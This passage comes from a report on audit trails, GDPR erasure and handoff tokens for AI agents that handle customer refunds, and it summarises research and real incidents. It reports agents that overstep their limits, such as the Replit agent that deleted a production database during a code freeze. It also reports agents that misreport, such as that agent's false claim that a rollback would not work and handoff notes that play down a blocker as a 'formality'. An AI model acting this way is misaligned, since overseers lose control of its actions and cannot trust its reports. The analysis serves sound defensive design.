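A few months after the refund, the shopper asks the retailer to erase her data. The GDPR gives her that right in many situations, but the retailer may keep data that it is legally required to keep or needs for legal claims. It can probably keep the payment record and the evidence of an ongoing dispute over the coat, but these exceptions don't justify keeping every chat she had with the agent.

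Deleting a record breaks a hash chain. Sharif proposes replacing the record with a tombstone, which keeps the original's identifier, time and link to the previous record but removes its content. In the earlier example, the handoff record stores 4b90 as the digest of the record of the denied refund. If a tombstone replaced that record, its digest would be different and the check would fail. The tombstone therefore stores 4b90 in a separate field, and the auditor's software accepts the break.

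This creates a new way to hide evidence. A vendor employee who wants to hide the denial could replace it with a tombstone that gives the shopper's GDPR request as the reason, and the software would accept this too. The draft also sets every tombstone's outcome to "success", so a count of denied refunds would miss this one. The tombstone keeps the original signature, but nobody can verify it because the signed content is gone.

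The retailer can limit the damage by holding its own copy and requiring a record of who requested each deletion and who approved it. It is probably better to keep readable personal data out of the chain. The chain would contain only keyed digests, with a separate key for each case, and an ordinary database would hold the text. To erase a case, the retailer would delete the text and destroy the key. The chain would stay intact and need no tombstone. It would still contain a random-looking value and a time for that case, and the retailer must check that no other field identifies the shopper.

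### Contract terms on logs

The GDPR requires a written contract when a vendor processes personal data for a client. The vendor may act only on the client's documented instructions, must help with audits, and must delete or return the data when the service ends, unless the law requires the vendor to keep it. These terms don't specify a log format or a deadline for handing over the denial record after a dispute, so the retailer has to negotiate both.

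The contract should state which company holds each record. In the coat example, the vendor would keep the agent's calls and the note, and send the retailer a copy as each case proceeds. The retailer would keep the approval and the scan status. The same clause needs to cover the model developer's copies, because the vendor's promise to delete its logs is of little use if the developer keeps the same text.

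The contract should also list who may read the logs and for what purpose. A vendor that uses conversations for its own purposes, such as improving its products, is no longer acting only on the retailer's instructions and takes on more duties under the GDPR. The retailer can prohibit this use or limit it to anonymous data.

A deadline for exports matters more than a general right of access. The retailer could require all records of a named case within five working days, in a documented format, with the readable text and whatever is needed to verify the digests. That right should last for some time after the contract ends, because disputes often begin when a client leaves.

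Deletion needs a schedule that allows for exceptions. For example, the vendor might delete conversations after six months but suspend deletion for any case that either side has marked as disputed. When the contract ends, the vendor should delete nothing until the retailer has confirmed that its exported records open and are complete.

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with the companies that supply their models and tools, covering the information and technical access the providers need to comply. The duty doesn't cover suppliers of free and open-source tools, unless they supply general-purpose models. The Omnibus kept that exemption and added fines for breaches of the duty. The coat agent's vendor probably has no such duty, but it could ask its model developer for similar terms, such as disclosure of the exact model version used for each call.

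The table sets out the position for the refund, with Germany as the example where national law decides the period.

| Duty | Holder | Content | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19: binding from 2 December 2027, but only if the agent falls under Annex III | Vendor | Automatically generated logs under its control | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6): same condition and date | Retailer | Automatically generated logs under its control | At least six months |
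| Accounting and tax law: binding | Retailer | The voucher for the €480 refund | Eight years in Germany |
| GDPR: binding | Retailer, and the vendor on its behalf | Only the personal data that the purpose needs | No fixed period; delete when no longer necessary |
| PCI DSS: binding by contract | Payment company, and the retailer or vendor if card data reach their systems | Access to card data, with user, time and result | 12 months, the latest three immediately available |
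| Logging standards and the Agent Audit Trail draft: voluntary | Whoever adopts them | As the chosen text specifies | The draft recommends six months for this agent |
| Contract between retailer and vendor: negotiable | Vendor for the denial and the note, with a copy to the retailer; retailer for the approval and scan status | The evidence needed to reconstruct the refund | Until claims expire, in Germany usually three years from the end of the year |

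## What is a handoff token and what should it carry?

A contract can require the vendor to keep the note its agent sent about the coat, but keeping it would not have stopped the refund. The staff member needed to know, before she approved, that two blockers were open and that she could resolve only one. A handoff token can give her this information in a fixed form that doesn't depend on how the agent words a note.

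The term "handoff token" has no settled meaning. It can refer to a short code that someone uses to claim a running session, or to a package that contains the state of the task. The package is also called a "handoff payload", "context package" or "escalation request". Neither the code nor the package is an access token or one of the text tokens used by a language model.

### A short code or a package

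Bernstein's *Session handoff* documents the short code. Bernstein is a program for running agents that lets users start a task in a terminal and continue it in a web dashboard. The terminal freezes the session and prints a random code of about 34 characters. The dashboard presents the code and takes over the session. The code works once, expires after five minutes and contains nothing about the task.

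This design suits one person switching screens. It would have failed in the coat case because the case waited 40 minutes. Even a staff member who claimed the session in time would have had to work out what she was supposed to decide.

*Escalate to a human agent*, a guide from the communication software company Twilio, comes closer to a package. It shows developers how to give an agent a handoff tool. The model calls the tool with a free-text reason, and the tool builds a payload with identifiers for the conversation, the customer's profile and the stored memory, plus any attributes the developer has added, such as a department or a priority. Most of this is still pointers to data elsewhere. Unless the developer adds a field for blockers, the model can report the missing scan only in the reason, where it could again call it a formality.

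A pointer leads to current data, but only for someone with access to the system that holds it. A package is a copy that the vendor can send to the retailer and an auditor can read years later, though it may be out of date when opened. For a handoff between two companies, the best design is probably a package with the few facts the decision depends on, links to the rest, and a short identifier for claiming the package.

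### From the denied request to the staff queue

Something has to trigger the handoff. Under Twilio's sample instructions, the model decides when to escalate, for example when the customer asks for a person, two attempts have failed or the conversation involves a billing dispute. tianpan.co's *The Warm Handoff Pattern*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends triggers written in code because models are bad at predicting their own success. It cites agents that predicted 70–75% success on tasks they completed only 20–35% of the time. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, uses a second program that watches the agent and intervenes when, for instance, it repeats the same call three times. Only three of Xu's 517 monitored runs led to a handoff, so the test provides little evidence of how well this works. In the coat example, the retailer's system had already denied the request, and that denial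 is a better trigger than any judgement by the model.

Next, the refund has to stop. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a component separate from the agent puts the case into a pending state. Until a person decides, the component blocks every change to the affected object, even changes the agent has permission to make. The agent may still read data and plan.

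If the warehouse records its scan as a change to the same order, a complete freeze would make the component refuse the scan that the refund is waiting for. The retailer should therefore freeze only the refund. Sill's *Human in the loop* describes a roughly similar payment product, which holds the transaction, returns an escalation number to the agent, and takes no money unless an authorised reviewer approves.

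The "handed-off" status that Twilio (2026) describes stops the agent's messages but doesn't suspend a refund. It disconnects the routing program from the chat once the case goes to staff, so that the shopper's messages don't go to two places.

The software then fills in the package and sends it to someone who can decide. In Sato's protocol, this is the first person on an ordered list. If delivery fails, the request goes straight to the next person.

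### Claim, decision and resumption

When the staff member claims the case, she becomes responsible for continuing it. Until then, the case sits in a queue, and the retailer should name someone responsible for that queue. The claim should also identify the staff member personally. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026), an early and deliberately incomplete draft, distinguishes the responsible participant from the actor who logged in. The two differ if, for example, she uses a colleague's account.

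Sato's version 04, dated 10 June 2026, lists five types of decision.

| Decision | Effect | In the coat case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The component checks the rules again and acts only if they permit it | The refund still fails if the scan is one of the rules |
| Approve with constraints | The same check, with conditions the person adds | The approval covers this order only and lasts an hour |
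| Redirect | A different action replaces the requested one, if the rules permit it | The agent asks the shopper for proof of posting |
| Terminate | The session ends and the agent loses its authority for it | Staff finish the case without the agent |
| Defer | The person gets more time, once | She waits for the afternoon's deliveries |

The second check after an approval is the most valuable part of the design. Sato has a person judge whether an action is appropriate and uses rules to determine whether it is permitted. Even if the note had completely misled the staff member, her approval of the €480 would not have lifted the scan requirement.

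The list has no option to simply refuse, so she would have to redirect the agent or end its session to turn down the refund. Sato's version 05, dated 30 June, adds "deny" for some requests, including requests for confirmation before an action. It also counts six main types, including approval of extra resources for the agent, which version 04 described but did not count.

A decision can come with a record of reasons, with a category, an explanation and, where relevant, a reference such as an incident number. This record is required for ending a session but optional for an ordinary approval, so nobody would have had to explain the coat refund. Version 05 also requires it for approvals in medicine, aviation and nuclear facilities. The software checks only that the text exists, so "ok" would pass as a reason. The retailer would learn more by making staff select the blocker they are resolving.

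The software should check the case before the agent resumes work, because, as tianpan.co warns, an agent may read a person's answer and carry on with its old plan. The software should mark the blocker that the person dealt with as resolved, look for others, and only then let the refund proceed. If the person changed the amount or supplied new information, the agent may have to redo earlier steps. If the case closes without an action, the token should record why, so that the agent doesn't try the refund again the next time the shopper writes.

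### When nobody replies

Sato gives each person on the list a time limit of at least 60 seconds. When it runs out, the request normally has to reach the next person within 30 seconds. If time runs out for everyone on the list, the case stays suspended by default, or the session ends if the company chose that in advance. The protocol allows automatic approval after some timeouts, but never for actions that the company has marked as high-value or that a rule sends to a person. The coat refund would fall under at least the second exclusion.

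Sill treats silence as a rejection and writes a signed record of it. That protects the retailer's money, but a shopper who did return her coat would lose her refund because nobody looked at the case. For refunds, it is fairer to keep the money on hold, pass the case to a team leader and tell the shopper about the delay.

### The status of Sato's draft

Version 07 of Sato's draft is dated 5 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. It is an individual Internet-Draft that the IETF has not endorsed. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), an earlier proposal that lets people confirm an agent's actions before they happen, has already expired.

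Version 05 leaves open how a pending case should pass from one company's systems to another's. The coat case raises this problem if the vendor runs the component that suspends the refund. If the retailer's order system suspends the refund instead, the suspension and the decision both stay inside the retailer, and the vendor only has to deliver its part of the package. The retailer also wouldn't have to trust the vendor to enforce the suspension.

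### What the package should contain

Amazon Web Services' (AWS) guidance *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* calls a handoff "a data contract before it is a workflow step". The sender has to know what to include and the receiver what to expect. AWS lists the task description, completed work, stored memory and the reason for the handoff. Sato's request adds the agent's confidence, the current state, the available actions, the people who may decide and their time limits. However, it lacks separate lists of completed actions and unmet conditions, both of which a person taking over a refund needs.

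It matters who fills in each field. The agent should write only what no other program can supply.

| Field | Content | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the end user wants | The agent |
| Completed actions | Each action and its effect on other systems | The audit trail |
| Current state | The values the decision depends on, and when they were read | The customer organisation's system |
| Reversibility | Whether the next action can be undone, and by whom | A setting for each tool |
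| Blockers | Each unmet condition and who may resolve it | The system that denied the request |
| Evidence | Links to audit records, with digests | The audit trail |
| Uncertainty | What nobody has established yet | The agent |
| Decision requested | One question and its possible answers | A template for each type of blocker |
| Deadline | When an answer is due and what happens otherwise | A setting chosen in advance |
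| Next owner | The person or role that must continue the task | The routing rules |

The system that denies a request has to report every rule the request broke, but many programs stop at the first failed check. If the retailer's system had reported only the €200 limit, the token would have listed one blocker and looked complete.

Uncertainty is more useful as a statement than as a score. A staff member who reads "The only evidence that the coat was posted is the shopper's message" knows what to check. She wouldn't know that from a confidence score of 0.93, which may be wrong anyway.

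tianpan.co's *The Escalation Protocol* (2026) illustrates the decision requested with a customer who wants an exception to a 30-day return policy. The policy doesn't specify whether it covers subscription items, so the agent asks the human to choose between refusing and making a documented exception. The post estimates that this decision takes 45 seconds, or 15 minutes if the human gets only a transcript. These times are illustrations rather than measurements, but a precise question clearly saves some reading.

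### The token for the coat

The token below was created at 14:04, just after the denial. Its names and values are invented.

```
{
  "schema": "refund-handoff/1.0",
  "handoff_id": "ho-5d20",
  "trace_id": "case-7f31",
  "created_at": "2026-10-07T14:04:10Z",
  "goal": "Shopper wants €480 back for a coat",
  "completed_actions": [
    {"action": "order lookup", "effect": "none"},
    {"action": "refund request, €480",
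     "effect": "none, request denied"}
  ],
  "state": {
    "order_version": 17,
    "refunded": "€0",
    "return_scan": "none",
    "read_at": "2026-10-07T14:04:08Z"
  },
  "next_action": {
    "action": "refund €480",
    "reversible": "only if the shopper pays it back"
  },
  "blockers": [
    {"id": "B1", "condition": "amount is above €200",
     "resolved_by": "support staff", "open": true},
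    {"id": "B2", "condition": "no warehouse scan",
     "resolved_by": "warehouse", "open": true}
  ],
  "evidence": [
    {"record": "lookup", "digest": "4b90..."},
    {"record": "denial", "digest": "e2a7..."}
  ],
  "uncertainty": "Only the shopper's message indicates
                  that she posted the coat",
  "decision_requested": {
    "resolves": "B1",
    "question": "May this refund exceed €200?",
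    "answers": ["yes", "no", "need more time"]
  },
  "deadline": "2026-10-07T16:04:00Z",
  "if_no_reply": "keep suspended, notify team leader",
  "next_owner": "support staff",
  "owner_after_yes": "warehouse",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The staff member can still answer "yes" without thinking about the scan. Her answer closes B1, and the case goes to the warehouse instead of the payment company. The coat never arrives, so B2 stays open and the retailer keeps its €480.

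This works only if the order system withholds payment while any blocker is open. If the token only appears on a screen and an approval still triggers the payment, the retailer depends on the staff member noticing B2. She would be more likely to notice it than with the agent's note, but she could still miss it when busy.

### Checking and protecting the token

AWS recommends giving the token format a version number so that receivers can tell what to expect. The receiving system should reject a token with missing or malformed fields. This check would catch a missing list of blockers but not an empty one, so the retailer also needs to compare the list with the denial in its own log.

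In Sato's protocol, the component signs the request and the person signs the decision. In version 04, the person's signature covers only the case identifier, her identity, the type of decision and the time, not the constraints she adds. If she approved up to €300 and someone changed the figure to €480, her signature would still be valid.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a narrower form of approval, in which the approver signs a digest of the exact action along with the relevant policy, a one-time number and a validity period. The staff member's approval would then apply only to €480 on this order. Kumaresan (2026) observes that approvals are often just a button in a chat tool, and that in many designs the service asking for the approval could fabricate it. The vendor's software should therefore never hold the key that signs for the retailer's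 staff.

Making the token single-use prevents two staff members from both claiming the coat case, and prevents the agent from using one approval for two refunds. These need separate checks, one on the claim and one on the payment. A claim should also expire, or the case will be stuck when someone claims it and goes home.

Anyone who obtains a short code like Bernstein's may be able to use it, since its documentation describes no check on who presents the code. A code that appears in a log or a forwarded email could let a stranger into the session, although only within five minutes. For a refund, staff should also have to log in, and the system should check that their role allows them to resolve the blocker. Sato accepts decisions only from people on the list for that case and hides the request from the agent, because the request contains those people's contact details.

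The order may also have changed while the token was pending. In 40 minutes, a colleague could have refunded the coat through the staff page, and a second payment would cost the retailer another €480. Before paying, the order system should compare the current order with version 17. If the version has changed, it should check the fields the decision depended on, such as whether a refund has already been made, and ignore others, such as the delivery address. If the warehouse has scanned the coat in the meantime, the system can close B2 without asking anyone.

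The comparison and the payment have to happen as one step. Otherwise, the colleague's refund could still slip in between them.

### What to summarise and what to link

tianpan.co suggests a briefing of two or three sentences that a person can read in 30 seconds, and a full history of the agent's actions that nobody has summarised. Xu would transfer the entire conversation along with the agent's partial results and an account of its reasoning. For a refund, that is a lot of text in which to find one missing scan.

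The token can summarize the shopper's story, because the staff member needs the gist and can open the chat if something seems odd. It should list blockers, amounts and the effects of completed actions exactly as the systems recorded them. The agent's note went wrong because it paraphrased a condition.

Twilio's staff software can show an AI-generated summary of the conversation, separate from the handoff payload. Even an accurate summary could leave out a scan if neither the shopper nor the agent mentioned it in the chat, so the retailer should show the blockers above any summary.

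Links keep the token short and avoid making more copies of personal data. But a link is useless if the staff member can't open the vendor's log, and the linked record may change or disappear. The token should therefore contain the decisive values themselves, such as "no scan", and a digest of each linked record.

### Recording what the staff member saw

Even with a complete token on file, the retailer may not know what the staff member saw on her screen. Her ticketing system might have cut the text after 200 characters or put the blockers behind a tab. Sato's version 05 prohibits systems that deliver a request from changing, shortening or summarising it. Its log requirements cover when a request went out, whether it arrived and what the person decided, but not what the screen displayed.

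The ticketing system can record what the reviewer saw by storing the text it displayed, the version of the screen layout, and which tabs she opened before she decided. A screenshot would also work, but it is harder to search and may capture other customers' data. If the token changed while she had it open, the record must show which version she answered. The system could include a digest of the displayed text in what she signs, which would link her approval to that exact text.

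Version 05 also requires each option to come with a neutral description of its consequences and a note on whether the option can be undone. Calling the scan a "formality" would probably break the rule on neutral wording. The retailer could apply the same rule to every sentence the agent writes for staff, though software can't reliably catch every slanted phrase.

Even a complete record of the screen can't prove that she read it. Sato tries to detect careless approval with a score based on response times, repeated answers and other behaviour. A low score combined with, for instance, three approvals in under ten seconds each blocks the person from approving anything for 30 minutes by default. This might catch someone who clicks through a queue, but it would also penalise someone who is fast because the cases are simple, and it means monitoring staff closely. The retailer could instead occasionally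 insert a test refund case with an obvious open blocker and see whether staff notice.

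## Do structured handoffs help whoever takes over?

A token that lists both blockers on the coat refund looks better than a note that calls one of them a formality, but testing whether it helps requires giving recipients the same unfinished case in different forms and comparing what they do. Two research teams did this in 2026 with language models as the recipients. The experiments with people are less direct, covering volunteers who approve an agent's actions and doctors who hand patients over to one another.

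### Coding agents that take over unfinished work

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much work an agent repeats when it takes over from another. One agent began 75 programming tasks from a public collection of real software problems. The researchers froze its files at up to three moments: its first change to the program, its first test result after that, and its first change after a failed test. This produced 181 handoff points. At each one, a successor received the original task and the frozen files, together with one of four kinds of background:

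- nothing more (repository only)
- the predecessor's complete event log (raw trace)
- a free-text summary of the log
- structured notes with fixed fields

A program filled in some of the structured fields, such as the changed files and the latest test result, and a model wrote the rest, such as what remained uncertain. Three openly available models, Qwen, Gemma and Devstral, each worked through every combination, for 2,172 runs in total. The table gives the median number of events (the successor's actions and the replies from its tools) and the share of tasks solved.

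| Background | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Raw trace | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Free summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Every kind of background saved the successor effort. The median number of events fell by 20–59%, and the amount of text the successor had to process fell by 42–63%. These percentages compare group medians. The savings were smaller when KC and Budathoki compared each run with the repository-only run from the same handoff point. For structured notes, the 95% intervals for the savings were 24–34% for Qwen, 17–28% for Devstral and 1–18% for Gemma. These figures don't include the work of writing the notes.

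The gains in solved tasks were smaller and less certain. The raw trace raised the share solved by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, while the two kinds of notes made a statistically clear difference only for Devstral. At 61 of the handoff points, the task was already solved and the successor only had to leave it that way. Devstral broke the solution in 23% of these cases when it had only the files, and in 7% when it had structured notes. This difference accounts for 10 of the 19 tasks it gained overall. It is probably the most relevant result for refunds, because a successor that doesn't know a step is complete may repeat it.

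Structured notes did not consistently beat free summaries. In one task, the structured record did not make clear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using it failed, while the free summary led to a solution. In another, only the structured notes worked, because they identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. A fixed format preserves the facts it has fields for but can lose others, so a handoff token should include at least one free-text field for information its designers did not expect.

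Successors with only the files generally needed the most steps when they took over after a failed test. The files didn't show what the predecessor had tested or why it had then changed the program. Similarly, an order page may show no trace of a refund request that the system denied, so a staff member who has only the order might not learn that anything went wrong.

### How a requirement becomes a caveat

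KC and Budathoki told the successors in their study to treat the notes as history and check them against the files. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, recipients could not see the full policy and were told to treat the handoff as authoritative. Their position is closer to that of a staff member who can see the agent's note but not the order.

Each of the 1,296 episodes in the main experiment had three stages. First, a reviewer model with the full records identified a blocker, such as a missing security approval for a document that someone wanted to send to an outside company. Next, a model wrote the handoff. An executor then read the handoff and chose an action from a fixed list. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, so any loss of that information happened when the handoff was written or when the executor acted on it.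 In one example, the model writing the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the executor asked to send the document.

Sun and colleagues divide a blocker into four parts. The agent's note about the coat kept only one of them.

| Part | Meaning | For the missing scan | In the agent's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop status | The action is forbidden for now | Do not pay | Reversed by the word "formality" |
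| Prerequisite | The condition that is still unmet | A warehouse scan | Mentioned |
| Authority | Who can resolve it | The warehouse | Missing |
| Fallback | What is allowed in the meantime | Hold the refund and ask for proof of posting | Missing |

When the handoff carried the blocker forward unchanged, no executor chose a forbidden action. The researchers then had models write handoffs under five kinds of pressure: to shorten the record, fit the blocker into an existing plan, go along with repeated claims that the risk was low, leave the approval to the next recipient, or rely on a similar earlier case. A blocker counted as deactivated if the handoff weakened or lost it, so that the action no longer clearly depended on resolving it.

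Leaving the approval to the next recipient deactivated 76.7% of blockers and led to forbidden actions in 60.8% of episodes. Summarising through several stages deactivated 97.2% of blockers but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of episodes. In a smaller test, a light summary deactivated a quarter of the blockers but caused no forbidden actions. A retailer that checks only for wrong payments would miss the deactivated blockers until a less careful recipient acted on the handoff.

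These rates do not measure how often notes go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers invented the tasks and designed the conditions to put blockers under pressure. The share of deactivated blockers also ranged from 16% to 70% across the six model configurations in the main experiment. A retailer could therefore ask its vendor to test the note-writing model on cases with known blockers before the agent handles real refunds.

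### Why the stop label mattered most

Sun and colleagues also tried to repair 64 bad handoffs. They restored all or some of the four parts and ran each version through two executor set-ups.

| Parts restored | Executor recognised the blocker | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All but the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All but the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0.0% |
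| All but the authority | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All but the fallback | 91.4% | 0.0% |

The full repair also replaced the recommended action in the handoff, so the executors received different advice as well as a better description. A separate test with newly written handoffs better isolated the effect of each part. Adding only the stop label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite reduced them to 73.4%.

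Much of this difference comes from the executor's instructions, which were to choose a safe alternative when the handoff contained an explicit blocker and to treat caveats as non-blocking. Without a stop label, "approval is missing" could be read as a caveat, and the executor went ahead. The experiment therefore shows that a label works well when the recipient has a rule about it. A person with no such rule might work out from the missing scan that she shouldn't pay, and she might also ignore a red label that she sees fifty times a day.

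The retailer can give its staff the same rule, that nobody pays while a blocker is open. The token for the coat marks the missing scan as "open" but doesn't include the rule that an open blocker forbids payment, and adding it would take almost no effort. Staff need the other three parts to resolve the case. With only the stop label restored, the executors stopped, but just 53.1% of the handoffs still contained the prerequisite. A staff member who reads only "do not pay" doesn't know that somebody has to look for the coat.

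### A safe outcome from a damaged record

Sun and colleagues also left the 64 bad handoffs unchanged and instructed the executor to check for visible authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, and stricter versions of the instructions reduced them to zero. The check worked because the executor no longer relied on the handoff alone to decide whether it could act. But 95.3% of the handoffs still weakened or omitted the blocker.

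An order system that blocks a refund for the coat until there is a scan has the same weakness, because the agent's note stays in the ticket. A colleague who opens the ticket a week later may believe the note and issue the refund through a staff page that lacks the check. Another agent could copy the sentence about the formality into its own summary. The order system should therefore add its reason for blocking the refund to the ticket, beside the note. It should not overwrite the note, which is evidence of what the agent told staff.

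### What people approve

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested people instead of models. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, using one of four screens. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file that it built from the raw invoices, but, as with the coat, the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

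| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. The last screen added no facts to the log, but it connected the relevant events and stated their combined effect in one place, without calling it a violation. For the coat, the statement might read: "This would pay €480 for a coat that the warehouse has not scanned." After statistical adjustment, organising the facts this way lowered the rate of unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point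 increase, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, the log and the organised screen did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also turned down slightly more legitimate ones, so at a retailer, some shoppers who had returned their coats would have to wait. The volunteers knew nothing about the agent's past record, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas a support worker may see one bad refund in several hundred. Hossain and colleagues showed only correct summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a misleading note like the one about the coat. They say deliberately wrong summaries need to be tested next.

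In a separate test without people, the same researchers had software block any request that it judged to break the restriction or could not check. With blocking, one agent carried out a violation in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The tasks differed from those the volunteers saw, so the error rates are not directly comparable. Still, the result supports having the order system itself check for the scan.

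### Automation bias and review fatigue

Companies often try to keep reviewers attentive by asking for their approval less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested one way of doing this with 113people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

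The standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that decided on each action individually. Going by Yan's numbers, the group with rules blocked about 40% and the other group about 60%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

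The people with fewer prompts did worse, which suggests that fatigue wasn't the main problem. However, the designs differed in several ways, and a single session of 18 actions can't show what happens after months of reviewing. The €200 limit works like one of these "ask" rules because it sends the decision to a member of staff, who may well say yes. The scan requirement should be a "never" rule until the warehouse has scanned the coat.

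For evidence on long-term habits, Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell on consent dialogs, the boxes that ask computer users to agree to something. They take it as evidence that people come to accept familiar dialogs without much thought. They also cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also increased their false confidence. Other work they cite suggests that explanations can make people rely too heavily on AI unless the explanations make checking easier. For the coat, a link to the scan status beside the blocker would therefore probably help more than another paragraph from the agent.

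*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) adds that passing a case to a person is ineffective if they lack the context, time or expertise to judge it. This is the researchers' assessment, not the result of a new experiment, but it fits the coat case, where the staff member lacked context.

### Evidence from hospital handovers

The best evidence that a structured handover can reduce human errors comes from medicine. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied doctors in training at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. The doctors learned a format called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the doctor who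 takes over repeats the main points back.

The researchers compared six months before the programme with the same calendar months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and harm from preventable errors fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Harm that better handovers could not have prevented stayed about the same, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

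The study had no randomised control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the fall in errors. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites, even though written and spoken handovers improved at all of them. Besides the handover format, the programme included a two-hour workshop, practice sessions, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign, and Starmer and colleagues could not determine which of these mattered most.

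A retailer that installs a token and trains nobody is therefore copying only part of what the hospitals did. It could easily add the repeating back by having the ticketing system require staff to name the condition that is still unmet before it accepts an approval. In the coat case, the staff member would then have had to look for the scan. But the retailer can't copy the conversation. A doctor can question the colleague who is going home, while the agent's answer to a question about its note may be no more reliable than the note.

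### From 15 minutes to 30 seconds

tianpan.co claims that support staff need an average of 15 minutes to prepare when they receive a raw chat transcript, and 30 seconds when they receive a structured package. The post calls this a 97% reduction in manual work. It doesn't name a study, a company or a number of cases, and it doesn't explain how anyone measured the times. Its list of links includes a vendor's page about handoffs from AI to people, which could be the origin, but nothing confirms this. A retailer shouldn't use the figure to calculate savings. Even if it were correct, it would measure only speed, and the staff member who approved the coat refund may have been very fast.

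We found no controlled trial comparing how customer support staff take over cases from an AI agent with and without a structured handoff, though one may exist. The current evidence for using handoff tokens in customer support comes from experiments with models, volunteers and doctors.

A retailer could run such a trial by creating test refunds with an open blocker, randomly giving staff either the agent's free-text note or a handoff token, and counting the wrong approvals. If the difference were as large as that between the plainest and best screens in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, about 40 test cases in each format would give an 80% chance of detecting it. At three test cases a day, that would take about a month. If the difference were only as large as that between the log and the organised screen, the trial would need about 460 cases in each format and take about ten months. Both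 estimates treat every decision as independent, so the retailer would need more cases if a few staff members made most of the decisions.

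## What did the records show after real incidents?

Investigators of a real incident don't start with the right answers, as a retailer running such a trial does. They have to work with whatever records the companies kept, and outsiders see only what someone chose to publish. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough published detail to compare. In the first three, people had set coding agents to work on their own company's software. In the fourth, an agent got into a government portal whose owner was not a customer of the company running the agent. All four became known because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often agents fail or how often good records settle a dispute.

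### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs an online platform where an AI agent writes and runs software on a user's instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using it when the agent deleted the production database behind his live application during a code freeze, when he had forbidden any changes. He announced the deletion on X on 18 July 2025, and the AI Incident Database gives the same date for the incident.

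Lemkin also shared screenshots of the agent's explanation. According to SFist (2025), the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes first. Tom's Hardware reports that it also gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. These statements are not system logs, and an investigator cannot learn from "panicked" which command ran or what permitted it.

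The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. He could check this statement, and it was wrong. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, and Vanlightly, a software blogger, writes that he did so by performing the rollback. But the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident entry that includes AI-generated text, describes "permanent data loss". Anyone using such entries to count incidents would record the wrong outcome for this one.

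A rollback can also make an incident harder to investigate. Replit's notice, which The Stack quotes, warns that a rollback covers database changes and the "AI conversation context". A user who restores his data may therefore lose his view of the conversation in which the agent explained what it was doing. Replit may keep another copy, but it is safer to export the conversation before rolling back.

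Lemkin and Replit largely agreed about responsibility. Lemkin blamed the tool for ignoring his orders. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the agent had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". He offered a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. These fixes suggest that the freeze was only an instruction to the model and that the agent still had permission to delete the data.

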